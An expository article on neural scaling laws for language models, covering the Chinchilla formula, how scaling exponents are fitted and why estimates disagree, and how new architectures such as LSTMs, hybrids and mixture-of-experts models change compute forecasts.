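# Scaling exponents across neural architectures, and what a new architecture does to capability forecasts

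## What a scaling law is and which parts of it an architecture can change

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a neural network's error from its size and the amounts of data and computation used to train it. For language models, the pattern is regular enough that developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to decide whether and how to build a model that costs thousands of times more. Most published curves describe a single design, the transformer. Forecasting a model with a different design requires knowing how much of the transformer's curve still applies, and that depends on which part of the formula the new design changes.

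### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

The error here is the loss. A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text that the model never trained on. It is measured in nats per token, and lower is better. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, about 14 percent, for the correct token.

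The loss falls as three quantities grow: the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the number of training tokens D, and the training compute C, which is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used in training. For an ordinary transformer, C ≈ 6ND. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives this by counting operations. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOPs. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds 4 more.

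The 6ND rule leaves out the computation that compares each token with the tokens before it. This omitted computation is n/(12d) times what the rule counts, where n is the length of the text window in tokens and d is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. At a width of 4,096, the omitted computation is 2 percent of what the rule counts for a window of 1,024 tokens, but exceeds it for a window of 65,536. 6ND is therefore a fair measure only for short texts, which matters when comparing a transformer with a design that avoids those token comparisons.

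### The Chinchilla formula and its frontier

The standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which most researchers call the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. The team trained more than 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted their final losses with

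L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, or floor, which even an ideal predictor would incur because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for using only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The coefficients A and B set the height of each penalty, and the exponents α and β set how fast each one shrinks as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues cite theory that would put α at 1/2 for simple two-layer networks and β at 1/2 for the kind of step-by-step optimisation that training uses.

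Now suppose a developer has a fixed budget C. A larger model leaves fewer tokens to train it on, since D = C/(6N), and the loss becomes a function of N alone:

L = E + A·N^−α + B·(6N/C)^β

The size penalty falls as N grows and the data penalty rises, so there is a minimum somewhere between. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, and multiplying through by N, gives

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

At the best split, then, the two penalties stand in a fixed ratio whatever the budget. Solving for N and D yields

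N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

Put these back into the formula and both penalties turn out to be proportional to the same power of C. The lowest loss available at each budget, the compute-optimal frontier, is therefore a single power law above the floor:

L_opt(C) = E + K·C^−γ, with γ = αβ/(α+β)

The Chinchilla values give γ = 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.154. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the reducible loss (the part above E), and halving the reducible loss takes roughly ninety times the compute. This exponent applies only to the loss after E, the floor, is subtracted, a distinction that *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) draws when comparing published values. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.050 without subtracting a floor, so their exponent is largely a different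 quantity rather than a conflicting estimate.

The expression for γ can also be written 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β, so the gain from a design that improves only one exponent is limited by the other. If β stays at 0.28, raising α from 0.34 to 0.40 lifts γ only from 0.154 to 0.165, and no value of α would lift it above 0.28.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters as proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)). When α and β are close, the ratio hardly changes with the compute budget, which is where the familiar guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their analysis by training Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher (280 billion parameters), and Chinchilla performed clearly better.

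The formula is an empirical fit, and published fits disagree. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted it to a partial reconstruction of the same data and got a data exponent of about 0.37, where the original fit had 0.28. The additive form is also an assumption. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that this form describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but that when it is used to predict high-compute runs from low-compute ones, it becomes less accurate as the gap in compute widens.

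### Four families of architecture

A dense transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention lets each token draw on all the tokens before it, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. "Dense" means that every parameter is used on every token, so the number of parameters, N, describes both how much the model can hold and how much compute it takes to run. Attention keeps a record of the whole preceding text, and the total compute it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A dense transformer's shape has little effect on its loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that a very wide model with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

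A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. N then splits into total parameters, which the model stores and which can exceed a trillion, and active parameters, which a single token uses. Compute depends on the active parameters, so 6ND should use that count. A formula for these models needs at least one more variable than the Chinchilla form, and *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) collects several candidate formulas.

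A linear-recurrent model replaces the growing record with a fixed-size state that it updates with each token. In Gated DeltaNet, one current version, the state is a table of numbers. Each update fades the old contents, partly erases what the table held under the new token's key, and writes in the new value. Compute grows in proportion to text length. Older recurrent networks were slow to train because they processed text strictly in order, but the linear form of the update lets hardware process many positions at once. A fixed-size state cannot hold everything, and *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that such models struggle to copy or look up earlier text.

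A hybrid model mixes recurrent and attention layers in the hope of getting efficient processing from the first and exact recall from the second. Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, repeats three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. In that configuration, a recurrent layer's state takes about 1 mebibyte regardless of text length, while a common memory-saving form of attention takes 128 mebibytes at 32,000 tokens. Other recent hybrids include Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H. Merrill and colleagues observe that the field still has no consensus on whether the advantages justify the risk of switching, partly because there are few controlled comparisons at large scale.

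### What a new design can change

The coefficients are the least controversial part of a scaling law for an architecture to change. If a new architecture lowers A or B and changes nothing else, its frontier lies below the old one and runs parallel to it on logarithmic axes. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that this is what usually happens. They hypothesize that generic mechanisms fix both exponents at 1/3, and hence the frontier exponent at 1/6, while architecture and data change the coefficients. In their formula, halving the size coefficient lowers the frontier's reducible loss by 29 percent, so the same loss can be reached with one-eighth of the compute at every scale. It also raises the optimal number of tokens per parameter eightfold.

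Researchers disagree about whether an architecture can change the exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues urged that future models and training methods aim to raise both. Liu and Gore expect mixture-of-experts models not to change them so long as the underlying mechanisms stay the same. Sometimes the choice of formula determines the answer before anyone fits it to data. Sengupta and colleagues list one form that multiplies the logarithm of model size by the logarithm of the number of experts, so adding experts changes the slope of the curve. In another, the granularity of the experts affects only the coefficient on size, which shifts the curve without changing its slope.

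Some architectures may change the floor, although Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the floor as varying with the dataset but constant across models. However, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the next token becomes more predictable, on average, when a predictor can see more of the preceding text. A design that loses track of distant text should therefore level off at a higher loss than one that keeps it. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study of scaling in high-energy physics, makes the broader claim that architecture, input features and optimiser jointly set the floor that a family of models can reach.

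Floors are also hard to detect. The physics study includes an artificial problem whose true floor the researchers knew in advance. Through most of the range, the frontier looked like a pure power law, with no sign of where it would flatten. A single Chinchilla-style fit to all the runs overestimated the floor by about 10 percent.

The best split between N and D depends on the other parts of the scaling law, because G and the powers in N_opt and D_opt contain only A, B, α and β. It still deserves separate attention, since a developer has to choose a split before training. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that generate text by gradually filling in a corrupted passage rather than writing from left to right. Their exponents resembled those of ordinary language models, but their best split used 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data and correspondingly smaller models,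 so training them at the usual ratio would have understated how well they can perform.

A wrong split of compute between model size and training data can look like a worse exponent. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla formula is correct and estimated how much compute efficiency a developer would lose by following the earlier advice of Kaplan and colleagues, which puts most of any extra compute into model size. With the architecture unchanged, the estimated loss in efficiency is 3.7-fold at about 10^22 FLOPs and grows beyond that.

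### Compute-equivalent gain

Forecasters usually express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new design cuts the compute needed to match the old design's loss. Gundlach and colleagues define this gain as a function f(C), such that the new design with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old design with compute C. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, calls an improvement scale-independent if f is constant and scale-dependent if it varies. One test at a single compute budget is enough to measure a scale-independent gain, but measuring a scale-dependent one requires tests at many budgets.

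Write the old frontier's reducible loss as aC^−p and the new one's as bC^−q, and assume that both approach the same floor. Equal loss means

a·C^−p = b·(C/f)^−q

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) · C^(1−p/q)

If p = q, the gain is (a/b)^(1/q) at every compute budget C. Because q is small, a modest difference in loss produces a much larger difference in compute. At the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, a design with 5 percent less reducible loss needs 1.4 times less compute to reach the same loss. If q is larger than p, the gain grows without limit as budgets rise. If q is smaller, the gain shrinks, and the old design has lower loss past a crossover budget of C = (b/a)^(1/(q−p)).

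Take exponents of 0.10 and 0.11. When the new design has the steeper curve, 1 − p/q is 1/11, and the gain grows like this:

| Increase in compute | Gain multiplies by (old 0.10, new 0.11) | Gain multiplies by (old 0.11, new 0.10) | Relative shift in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1.5 | 0.63 | 4.5% |
| 10,000-fold | 2.3 | 0.40 | 9% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 3.5 | 0.25 | 13% |

Small-scale experiments often span about two orders of magnitude, over which the two curves drift apart by 4.5 percent of the reducible loss, or 0.045 nats if the reducible loss is around 1. Changing a transformer's depth and width can shift the loss by as much, and so can a badly chosen learning rate. But suppose a developer measures a twofold compute gain at 10^20 FLOPs and wants to predict the gain at 10^26. With equal exponents, the gain is still twofold. With the steeper new curve, it is sevenfold. With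 the shallower one, the advantage disappears at about 10^23 FLOPs, and at 10^26 the new design needs twice the compute of the old. The crossover point is even more sensitive to error. With exponents only 0.01 apart, a 1 percent error in the ratio b/a moves it by a factor of 2.7.

All of this assumes that both designs level off at the same loss. If the new design levels off at a higher loss, there are losses it never reaches, and the gain is undefined there. If it levels off at a lower loss, the gain eventually grows in proportion to compute, whatever the exponents are.

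A forecast for a new architecture therefore needs all four parts of the scaling law: the coefficients, exponents, floor and best split. Some of these are much easier to measure with small models than others. A developer would like to reuse as many of the transformer's values as possible, so they need to know which ones carry over to the new design and which they must measure again.

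## How exponents are measured and why estimates disagree

Researchers estimate an exponent by training a set of models and fitting a formula to the final losses, so the result depends on which runs they chose, how well they tuned them and which formula they used. Most published values come from one of two procedures in the Chinchilla paper.

### Constant-compute sweeps

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the simpler procedure, which finds the best model size at each of several compute budgets. For each budget C, a researcher trains models of different sizes N, each on D = C/(6N) tokens. The smallest models lack capacity and the largest see too little data, so the plot of loss against log N, called an IsoFLOP curve, is U-shaped. The researcher fits a parabola to this curve and takes the size at its minimum, N*. They then fit a straight line to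 log N* against log C across the budgets. The slope of that line is the allocation exponent a = β/(α+β), which describes how fast the best model size grows with compute.

The allocation exponent a depends only on the ratio of α to β. It is 0.5 whether both are 0.3 or both are 0.4, but the frontier exponent γ is 0.15 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. To estimate γ, researchers take the lowest loss at each compute budget C and fit E + K·C^−γ to those values. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this fit in whichever of its proposed tests for new architectures needs the least compute. That test estimates E, K and γ from five training runs of between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs.

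A parabola only approximates a true IsoFLOP curve, and when α and β differ, the minimum of the fitted parabola misses the true optimum. Czech and colleagues fitted parabolas to noise-free data generated from the Chinchilla formula, with model sizes from one-sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum. The fits recovered the slope of the allocation line exactly, but their intercept was off by 4.1 percent. Errors grow when the range of sizes is not centred on the optimum. For Meta's Llama 3, the parabola method gave about 60 percent more training tokens than a direct fit to the same runs, an error that would waste 6.5 percent of a 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP budget. Off-centre sweeps are a particular risk for a new architecture because nobody yet knows where its optimum is.

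### Fitting the whole formula at once

The alternative is to fit E, A, B, α and β together, using every run whatever its budget. A program searches for the five values that minimise the mismatch between predicted and measured log losses. The usual measure is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones, so a few failed runs do not dominate the fit. The search can settle on a poor solution, so Hoffmann and colleagues started it from 4,500 combinations of values and kept the best result.

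Their search still stopped too early because, according to *Chinchilla Scaling*, the program averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made further improvements look negligible. The same fault produced an implausibly narrow interval for the allocation exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) independently recovered the data from the published figure and got an interval more than forty times as wide.

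Some uncertainty remains even with a better search for the best-fitting parameters. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard procedure to four published sets of training runs, then looked for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well. When they extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest training budget, the compute required to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits. Imperfect searching accounts for some of that range, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1 percent of the best achievable match still differed 75-fold.

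The choice of runs can make the problem worse. If every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, N and D rise in proportion and both penalties shrink together, so the data cannot show how much each contributes. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) therefore recommends training at several ratios.

### How an error in the floor changes the slope

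The floor causes trouble in both procedures, because the exponent describes only the loss above it. Write the true reducible loss as r = K·C^−γ, and suppose a researcher sets the floor too high by ε. They then measure the slope of r − ε, which is

γ′ = γ·r/(r − ε)

Overestimating the loss floor makes the curve look steeper, and underestimating it makes the curve look shallower. Suppose the true exponent γ is 0.154 and the reducible loss falls from 1 to 0.49 nats over a hundredfold increase in compute. If the estimated floor is 0.1 nats too high, a pure power law through the two endpoints has an exponent of 0.18, but it stays within 0.008 nats of the true curve over that range. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, estimated that a measured loss near 3 nats varies randomly by about 0.002 nats on one dataset and 0.01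 on another. A handful of runs on the noisier dataset would not be enough to detect the error.

Refits of the Chinchilla runs show the same trade-off. The frontier exponents below follow from each fit's published α and β:

| Fit to the Chinchilla runs | Floor E | Frontier exponent γ |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded values | 1.69 | 0.155 |
| *Chinchilla Scaling* | 1.82 | 0.178 |
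| Czech and colleagues, Huber loss | 1.83 | 0.181 |
| Czech and colleagues, squared error in log loss | 1.89 | 0.196 |
| Czech and colleagues, squared error in loss | 1.91 | 0.199 |

The last three rows use the same 217 runs and differ only in how the fit weights errors. Two architectures with separately fitted floors could therefore get different slopes from noise alone. Forcing them to share a floor prevents this but assumes that both level off at the same loss, which a comparison might need to test.

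Smaller models give steadier slopes because their losses are further from the floor. Gundlach and colleagues fixed the floor at 1.9 and found that other reasonable values barely changed their exponents. Their main comparisons sit at reducible losses of 2.5 to 3.4 nats, where an error of 0.1 in the floor changes the exponent by only 3 or 4 percent. But such runs contain little information about the floor.

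The exponent that fits the data most closely does not always give the best forecast. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) measured how an image classifier's error fell with the number of training examples. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fit the data almost equally well. The closest fit was 0.24, but 0.40 gave the best predictions for larger training runs. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an exponent by how well it predicts runs left out of the fit.

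### How far dense transformers disagree with one another

Hoffmann and colleagues' published values imply a frontier exponent of 0.154. Gundlach and colleagues report 0.093 for their own transformers and quote a range of 0.092 to 0.106 from Porian and colleagues. Liu and Gore propose a theoretical value of 1/6, or about 0.167. All of these exponents are for dense transformers, with a floor subtracted from the loss.

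Differences in training text and tokenizer probably explain part of the spread. Gundlach et al. and Porian et al. both trained on web text with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, and their exponents agree, while Hoffmann et al. used a different tokenizer and different data. Model size also varied, with the largest models having 29 million parameters in Gundlach et al.'s scaling experiments, 901 million in Porian et al.'s and over 16 billion in Hoffmann et al.'s.

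Gundlach and colleagues measured a gap of 0.026 between the exponents of transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent design. Hoffmann's and Porian's exponents for transformers differ by about twice that. So comparing a new architecture's exponent with a transformer exponent from another paper is of little use unless both were measured with the same data, tokenizer, compute accounting and fitting method.

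Allocation exponents vary just as much. In a table of published values compiled by Czech and colleagues, transformers have an allocation exponent of 0.458 in Merrill and colleagues' hybrid study and 0.575 in a study of xLSTM, a linear-recurrent design. That difference is larger than the one between the transformer and the purely recurrent model within either study. The recurrent model also has the higher exponent in Merrill and colleagues' study but the lower one in the xLSTM study.

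### The Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreement

The most consequential known error of this kind involved the transformer. In Kaplan and colleagues' raw measurements, the best model size grew as C^0.88, where C is training compute. They adjusted this to C^0.73 to compensate for an unsuitable batch size, the amount of text a model processes between parameter updates. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.5, which means that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion.

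Porian and colleagues reproduced the Kaplan result and then removed its causes one at a time, in more than 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first corrected the parameter count, because Kaplan and colleagues had left out both the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, and the final layer, which turns the model's output into probabilities. Embeddings use almost no compute, but the final layer uses a substantial amount, and in the smallest model it holds 94 percent of the parameters that do the computing. From the smallest model to the largest, the correct count rises 174-fold, while Kaplan's rises about 2,500-fold and so exaggerates how fast the best model size grows.

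Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. During warm-up, at the start of training, the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) climbs to its full value. Small models had to train for longer than was efficient to get past it, so the estimated best model size was too low at small compute budgets. Kaplan and colleagues also fixed the batch size at about half a million tokens, which left small models with only a few hundred updates.

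| Setup, with corrections added in turn | Allocation exponent, OpenWebText2 | Allocation exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan reproduction | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Final layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warm-up scaled to model size | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimizer settings tuned by model size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the gap to learning-rate decay, the gradual lowering of the learning rate towards the end of training. Matching the decay to each run closed little of the gap, and the final setup reached an exponent of 0.5 without any decay.

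A loss curve can look believable even when the allocation rule from the same runs is badly wrong. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, the frontier from the Kaplan reproduction nearly coincided with the fully corrected one, because poor training raised the losses while the faulty count understated the compute, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

Leaving small models untuned also makes a scaling curve look steeper than it is. At small budgets, shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by as much as 0.5 nats, but at larger budgets they made little difference. An unfamiliar architecture is more likely than a transformer to be poorly tuned at small budgets, and could appear to scale better for that reason alone.

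To estimate what Kaplan's rule costs, Gundlach and colleagues inserted its choices, N = 3.6 × 10^−6 · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27, into the Chinchilla formula. The reducible loss becomes

r(C) = 28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.3/C^0.0756

With the best split, reaching a reducible loss r takes 5.4 × 10^19 / r^6.5 FLOPs. Dividing the compute actually spent by this amount gives the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule:

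M(C) = 1.85 × 10^−20 · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.3/C^0.0756)^6.512

The gain M is 1.0 at 10^19 FLOPs, 1.2 at 10^20, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. The two rules perform about equally well around 10^19, so a comparison at that scale would not have revealed the problem. At very large budgets the data penalty dominates, and M grows as C^0.508. The reducible loss then falls only as C^−0.076, half as steeply as on the optimal frontier, even though the architecture is the same. The exact factors depend on Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, which later fits have revised. But the same thing could happen to any new architecture that researchers test at the transformer's usual ratio of tokens to parameters.

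### Tuning each architecture separately

The best learning rate and batch size change with scale. In Porian and colleagues' tuned setup, the learning rate falls from 0.013 for the 5-million-parameter model to 0.0024 for the 901-million one, while the batch grows from 20 sequences of text to 640. These settings may change differently in another architecture, so Gundlach and colleagues ran a separate learning-rate search for each design, trying eight rates at each of eleven sizes and fitting a power law to the best ones. But they kept the batch size fixed, and they acknowledge that a more thorough search might improve how LSTMs scale.

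Wang and colleagues measured how much such settings differ between Qwen3.5, which alternates three recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers with one full-attention layer, and OLMo3, which replaces the recurrent layers with attention over a limited window. With M as training FLOPs per token, the best learning rates are 421·M^−0.408·D^−0.152 for Qwen3.5 and 269·M^−0.389·D^−0.154 for OLMo3. For a model of a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the two formulas give learning rates within about 7 percent of each other, even though their constants differ widely. The best batch sizes differ by about 18 percent. These figures support Wang and colleagues' position that researchers can reuse a baseline's settings when the new design is similar to it, but they are not evidence about less similar designs.

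Their formula gives the loss added by a wrong learning rate. For Qwen3.5 at 20 tokens per parameter, a rate four times too high or too low adds about 0.05 nats at 10^18 FLOPs and half that at 10^20. Such an error in one of two architectures would by itself narrow or widen the gap between them by about 0.025 nats over that range, more than half the change that exponents of 0.10 and 0.11 would produce.

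Hyperparameter transfer avoids repeating the search at every model size. The best-known method, maximal update parametrization or μP, adjusts each layer's initial weights and learning rate according to its width, so that an update changes the layer's output by a similar amount in narrow and wide models. A developer can then tune a narrow model and reuse its learning rate in a much wider one. The rules depend on how each type of layer combines its inputs, so those for standard transformer layers may not suit a mixture-of-experts router or a recurrent state. Researchers have derived separate rules for both.

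Models also change in more than width as they grow, and basic μP does not cover changes in the amount of training data. In the Qwen3.5 formulas, training the same model on ten times as much data lowers the best learning rate by about 30 percent and triples the best batch size. Short tuning runs miss this effect too. Gundlach and colleagues tuned on 5 percent of the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens. If their models behaved like Qwen3.5, the best learning rate for a run twenty times longer would be lower by a factor of about 1.6. Even Wang and colleagues found that their predicted settings differed from the best measured ones in longer training runs, so they searched again.

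### Whether the optimizer changes the exponent

An optimizer is the rule that turns error signals into parameter updates. If the optimizer can change an exponent, comparing two architectures trained with different optimizers does not isolate the effect of architecture. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Jain and Ramani found that the optimizer had a large effect on the exponent in random-feature regression, a simplified setting in which the network's internal features are random and fixed and training adjusts only the weights that combine them. They compared five optimizers on data with six spectra, which differ in how quickly variation falls off from the strongest patterns in the data to the weakest.

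Plain gradient descent learns weak patterns slowly. Preconditioned optimizers rescale the updates to compensate, and in these experiments they consistently produced steeper scaling curves. On data with a spectrum similar to that of natural language, the exponent for model size was about 0.12 with gradient descent and 0.31 with the full natural gradient, a thorough form of preconditioning.

Gundlach and colleagues saw no such difference in real transformers of roughly 2 to 29 million parameters. The curve for Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, was nearly parallel to the curve for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Training with SGD was less stable, though, and they could hardly scale it at batch sizes above 128.

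The two results are compatible. Adam rescales each parameter separately, which is a much cruder correction than the full natural gradient, and a transformer can learn its features while the regression model cannot. The experiments also measured different exponents, one for model size and one for compute. Jain and Ramani do not settle whether their effect applies to large language models, and they mention recent evidence that the advantage may fade with scale. The transformer result is closer to practice, but it comes from one pair of optimizers at very small scale.

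### Other formulas

Everything so far has assumed that the Chinchilla formula is the right one to fit. Because it adds the size and data penalties, it implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on 404 earlier training runs and found that larger models gain more from extra data. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in its own runs. Videau and colleagues propose

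L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

This is the Chinchilla formula when k = 1, and size and data reinforce each other when k is below 1. On the team's own runs, the average error in predicting three much larger models fell from 5.17 to 0.70 percent. On the 404 earlier runs, the equivalent error fell only from 2.46 to 2.31 percent, although predictions closer to the fitted range improved clearly. Wang and colleagues also found that the coupled formula fitted both of their architectures better. The additive version was least accurate at the smallest and largest budgets, and errors at the largest budgets harm forecasts most.

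The extra parameter changes what the exponents mean. The size penalty now shrinks as N^−kα when data is unlimited, and the frontier exponent becomes kαβ/(α+β), so an α from a coupled fit can't be compared with one from an additive fit, even for the same runs. Interaction terms also require more varied data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* calculates that a formula with a separate interaction term may need data from at least three different token-to-parameter ratios.

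Exponents may not be constant. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) analyses how the allocation exponent changes with budget when each penalty is a sum of several power laws. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula made of power-law segments with smooth bends between them. This formula gave the most accurate extrapolations in 8 of 9 language tests and 14 of 23 image tests. Three of the language tests used a recurrent model, and in the one of those three that measured loss, the new formula's error was about one-seventh of the additive formula's.

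Caballero and colleagues demonstrated a limit to this flexibility on an artificial task where a network shows no progress for hundreds of steps and then improves. Even with noise-free simulated data, they could predict the curve beyond a bend only if some of the fitted points were close enough to the bend. If an architecture's curve bends at 10^23 FLOPs, a sweep that stops at 10^20 may show only a straight power law.

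## The change from LSTMs to transformers, and the first broad comparisons

The strongest reported case of an architecture changing the exponent is the move from LSTMs, the leading language models of the mid-2010s, to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at small scale and found that the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. The transformer had a sevenfold advantage in their small experiments, which grows to several hundredfold when their curves are extrapolated to recent compute budgets. Earlier studies disagreed about whether architecture affects the exponent.

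### How an LSTM works

LSTM stands for long short-term memory. The network reads text one token at a time and carries two lists of u numbers forward: a cell, which serves as its memory, and the output from the previous step. At each token it uses the new input and its previous output to compute a list of candidate values and three gates, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. It then updates the cell entry by entry:

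new cell = (forget gate × old cell) + (input gate × candidate values)

The forget gate erases an entry when its value is near 0 and preserves it when its value is near 1. The output gate controls how much of the cell the layer passes on. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) count u(2u + 1) parameters for each of the three gates and for the candidate values, so a layer has 4u(2u + 1) in all.

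An LSTM, like the newer linear-recurrent models, stores all its information about earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens.

### The small-scale experiments

Gundlach and colleagues compared a transformer with current components, a "retro" transformer and a one-layer LSTM on C4, a large collection of web text. The retro transformer had the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule of early models, and the LSTM was based on a strong recipe from 2017. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. All used 128-token windows, and the researchers searched for a learning rate separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors.

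Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual ratio, so that no run would stop before reaching the frontier. The team then took the lowest loss any run reached at each amount of compute from 10^16 FLOPs upward. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats from these losses and fitted a power law.

| Design | Exponent | Coefficient | Fitted reducible loss at 10^16 FLOPs | At 10^17 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
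| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 2.80 | 2.26 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 2.82 | 2.30 |
| One-layer LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 3.36 | 2.88 |

Gundlach and colleagues treat the two transformers as having the same exponent. A difference of 0.004 would multiply the gain by about 1.8 between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOPs, but small tuning errors could easily produce that difference. The LSTM's exponent is much further from those of the transformers.

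The post-2017 changes also improved efficiency less in combination than separate tests suggested. When the team tested components one at a time, moving the normalization step improved efficiency by 87 percent and a newer position encoding improved it by 44 percent. Multiplying the gains from all the components predicts that the modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. A forecaster who multiplies published gains can therefore badly overestimate the total. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, likewise found that changes to the model between GPT-2 and OLMo-2 mattered much less than better training data.

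### What the curves imply at larger budgets

Putting the LSTM and modern transformer fits into the formula for compute-equivalent gain gives

f(C) = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093) · C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 0.00024 · C^0.28

The gain is about 7 at 10^16 FLOPs, 14 at 10^17 and 340 at 10^22. It nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

Here C is the LSTM's budget, so an LSTM trained with 10^22 FLOPs would match a transformer trained with 340 times less compute. If the transformer had the 10^22 FLOPs instead, an LSTM would need about 3,200 times as much compute to match it, because LSTMs improve more slowly with compute. When two exponents differ, quoting a gain "at 10^22 FLOPs" is incomplete without saying which model has that budget.

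Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a total gain of 3,360 over an LSTM by 2023, at a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs. They divide it into three factors:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's split of model size and data | 352 |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Changes whose gain does not depend on compute | 2.6 |

The first two factors multiply to about 1,300. For the retro transformer, the rounded fits give about 1,400 if the budget is the transformer's and about 230 if it is the LSTM's, so the totals appear to use the transformer's budget. The 2.6 includes a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which other researchers dispute.

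Because gains multiply, the paper compares their logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the logarithm of the total gain, and the change of architecture alone makes up 72 percent. Both shares depend on the compute budget and the version of the fits. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory that ran the study, gave 91 percent at 2 × 10^23 FLOPs in its summary of an earlier version. At 10^16 FLOPs, the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected over ten years under Moore's law.

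### How much the extrapolation can bear

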